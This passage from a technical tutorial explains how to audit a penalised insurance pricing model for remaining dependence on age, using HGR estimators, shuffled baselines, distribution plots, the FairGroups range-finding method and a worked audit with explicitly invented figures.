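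Petrulionyte and colleagues avoid groups by estimating the conditional mean with a regression, as they do in training. They fit the regression on one part of the evaluation data, compute DPVar on the rest, and rotate the parts. When they replaced the neural regression with an ensemble of decision trees, the two sets of DPVar values had a correlation of 0.999 across 60 evaluations. The choice of estimator therefore mattered far less than it did for HGR in the crime experiment.

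### Seeing what kind of dependence remains

A plot can show how prices vary with age, which a single score cannot. The auditor divides the drivers into age bands and draws lines for the average price and the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the average line slopes or bends, drivers of some ages pay more on average than others. If it is flat but the outer lines move apart, prices at those ages are more variable. Redrawing the lines after each of a hundred random shuffles of the drivers' ages gives a grey band that shows how much of the movement could be chance.

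Lee and colleagues also suggest checking the whole distribution numerically with a Jensen-Shannon score. This score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each group's distribution of predictions from the overall distribution, averaged in proportion to group size. They found that a very large λ can distort the groups' distributions even when the penalty term looks small.

If all three lines are flat but HGR is clearly above its baseline, plots of the fitted f and g may explain why. The plot of g shows which ages the estimator separates, and the plot of f shows which prices go with them. When only the spread varies with age, as in the disc example, f is U-shaped.

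An auditor can plot f and g for the polynomial, neural and RDC estimators, but some wiggles in the curves may be artifacts of the fit. When Giuliani and Lombardi fitted transformations to noisy points on a circle, the neural curves overfitted in some regions and the degree-5 polynomials became unstable near the edges. Degree-2 polynomials, which match the true pattern, were more stable. Fitting f and g separately on two halves of the data shows which features appear in both.

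### Finding the ages affected

An HGR of 0.3 does not reveal whether the young or the old are worse off. The data-driven bands of Shilova and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, can show this. Their method, FairGroups, is designed for yes-or-no outcomes such as loan approval. It looks for the ranges of the attribute that maximise

Σ (share of people in range k) · (approval rate in range k − overall rate)².

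With two ranges, this equals π(1 − π) · gap², where π is the share of people in one range and gap is the difference between the two rates. The weight π(1 − π) keeps the method from picking out a tiny group with an extreme rate.

For prices, the average price in each range can replace the approval rate. In the U-shaped tariff, the best single split, at either about 29 or about 71, gives a gap of 85 euros. With three ranges, the best boundaries are at about 31 and 69, and the average price is 425 euros in the middle range and 523 euros in each outer range.

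The algorithm divides the attribute into a grid, calculates the rate for every possible range once, and then tries every combination of ranges. With one grid step per year from 20 to 80, there are 1,711 ways to form three ranges and 455,126 ways to form five. K-means clustering is a faster approximation when the rate only rises or only falls with the attribute. If the rate rises and then falls, K-means may put two separate ranges into one group.

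Shilova and colleagues tested FairGroups and K-means on 50,000 simulated people whose approval rate rose in five steps from 10% to 90%. They scored each grouping by the Rand index, the share of pairs of people on whom the found and true groupings agree. FairGroups scored 0.99 and K-means scored 0.97. When most people had values near the middle of the range, FairGroups still scored 0.97, but K-means fell to 0.80.

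They then examined a model that labels photographs of faces as attractive or not, a target they call biased and chose only for illustration. Splitting skin tone at the usual threshold between lighter and darker gave two groups with rates close to the overall average, so an auditor might have concluded that the model was fair. The ranges chosen by FairGroups showed a clear disparity. Adjusting the scores separately within each of these ranges cut the HGR with skin tone from 0.126 to 0.039, while adjusting them within the six standard skin types cut it only to 0.095. Accuracy fell from 79% to about 78% in both cases.

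A search over thousands of partitions will also find gaps that arise by chance. The auditor can choose the boundaries on half of the held-out data and measure the gap on the other half, or rerun the search on every shuffle. The user also has to choose the number of ranges.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. An insurer trains a price model with a neural HGR penalty and holds back 2,000 policies. At the end of training, the adversary's estimate of HGR is 0.03. An auditor then uses the held-back policies to measure the remaining dependence. The last three columns are for the penalised model and come from 999 shuffles, or 99 for the neural networks because they are slower.

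| Measure | No penalty | With penalty | Shuffled average | Shuffled 95th percentile | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGR, polynomials of degree 5 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| HGR, RDC | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| HGR, new networks, fitted and measured on different halves | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| FairQuant, euros | 31 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0.23 |
| Variance in claim costs explained | 5.0% | 1.8% | | | |

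All three HGR estimates are far above 0.03 and above every shuffled score, so the adversary missed a dependence that other estimators detected.

FairQuant, by contrast, is no higher than chance would produce, and the corrected variance is consistent with this. The 50 group averages have a variance of 103 square euros, and sampling noise accounts for 89 of them, since each average covers 40 drivers and prices have a standard deviation of about 60 euros. The remaining 14 correspond to a typical difference of less than 4 euros between ages.

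The plot shows that the average quote is about 360 euros at every age, but the spread still depends on age. The middle 80% of quotes run from 264 to 456 euros for drivers under 30 and from 290 to 430 euros for everyone else.

To find out who receives the expensive quotes, the auditor applies the grouping method to whether a quote exceeds 460 euros. The best split is at age 30. Of the 400 drivers under 30, 36 (9.0%) have such a quote, compared with 55 of the 1,600 older drivers (3.4%). None of the 999 searches on shuffled data produces as strong a split. Because the auditor chose the 460-euro threshold from the plot, they check the result on a separate part of the data.

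Across five splits, the polynomial estimate ranges from 0.17 to 0.23 and the best boundary from 28 to 32. These splits reuse the same policies, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the model would behave on another insurer's customers. Records can also be related to one another, so an insurer could calculate uncertainty by resampling whole households, as Petrulionyte and colleagues did with states instead of single communities in their crime experiment.

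The model meets mean demographic parity to within a few euros but not full demographic parity, and it has lost almost two thirds of its explanatory power.

### Warning signs

- **Only the trained adversary gives a low score.** In the worked audit, its 0.03 would have hidden an HGR of about 0.2.
- **The score is no higher than the shuffled baseline, but there are few data.** With 200 held-back policies instead of 2,000, polynomials of degree 5 would give about 0.25 on average for shuffled ages, and the 95th percentile would be about 0.33. A model with a true HGR of 0.2 would often score below that. An auditor can check whether the sample is large enough by adding a known age effect to the prices and seeing whether the test detects it.
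- **The predictions are nearly constant.** Lee and colleagues note that a model that predicts the same value for everyone can satisfy a fairness constraint and still be useless. The signs are a very small spread of predictions and an error close to that of a single average price.
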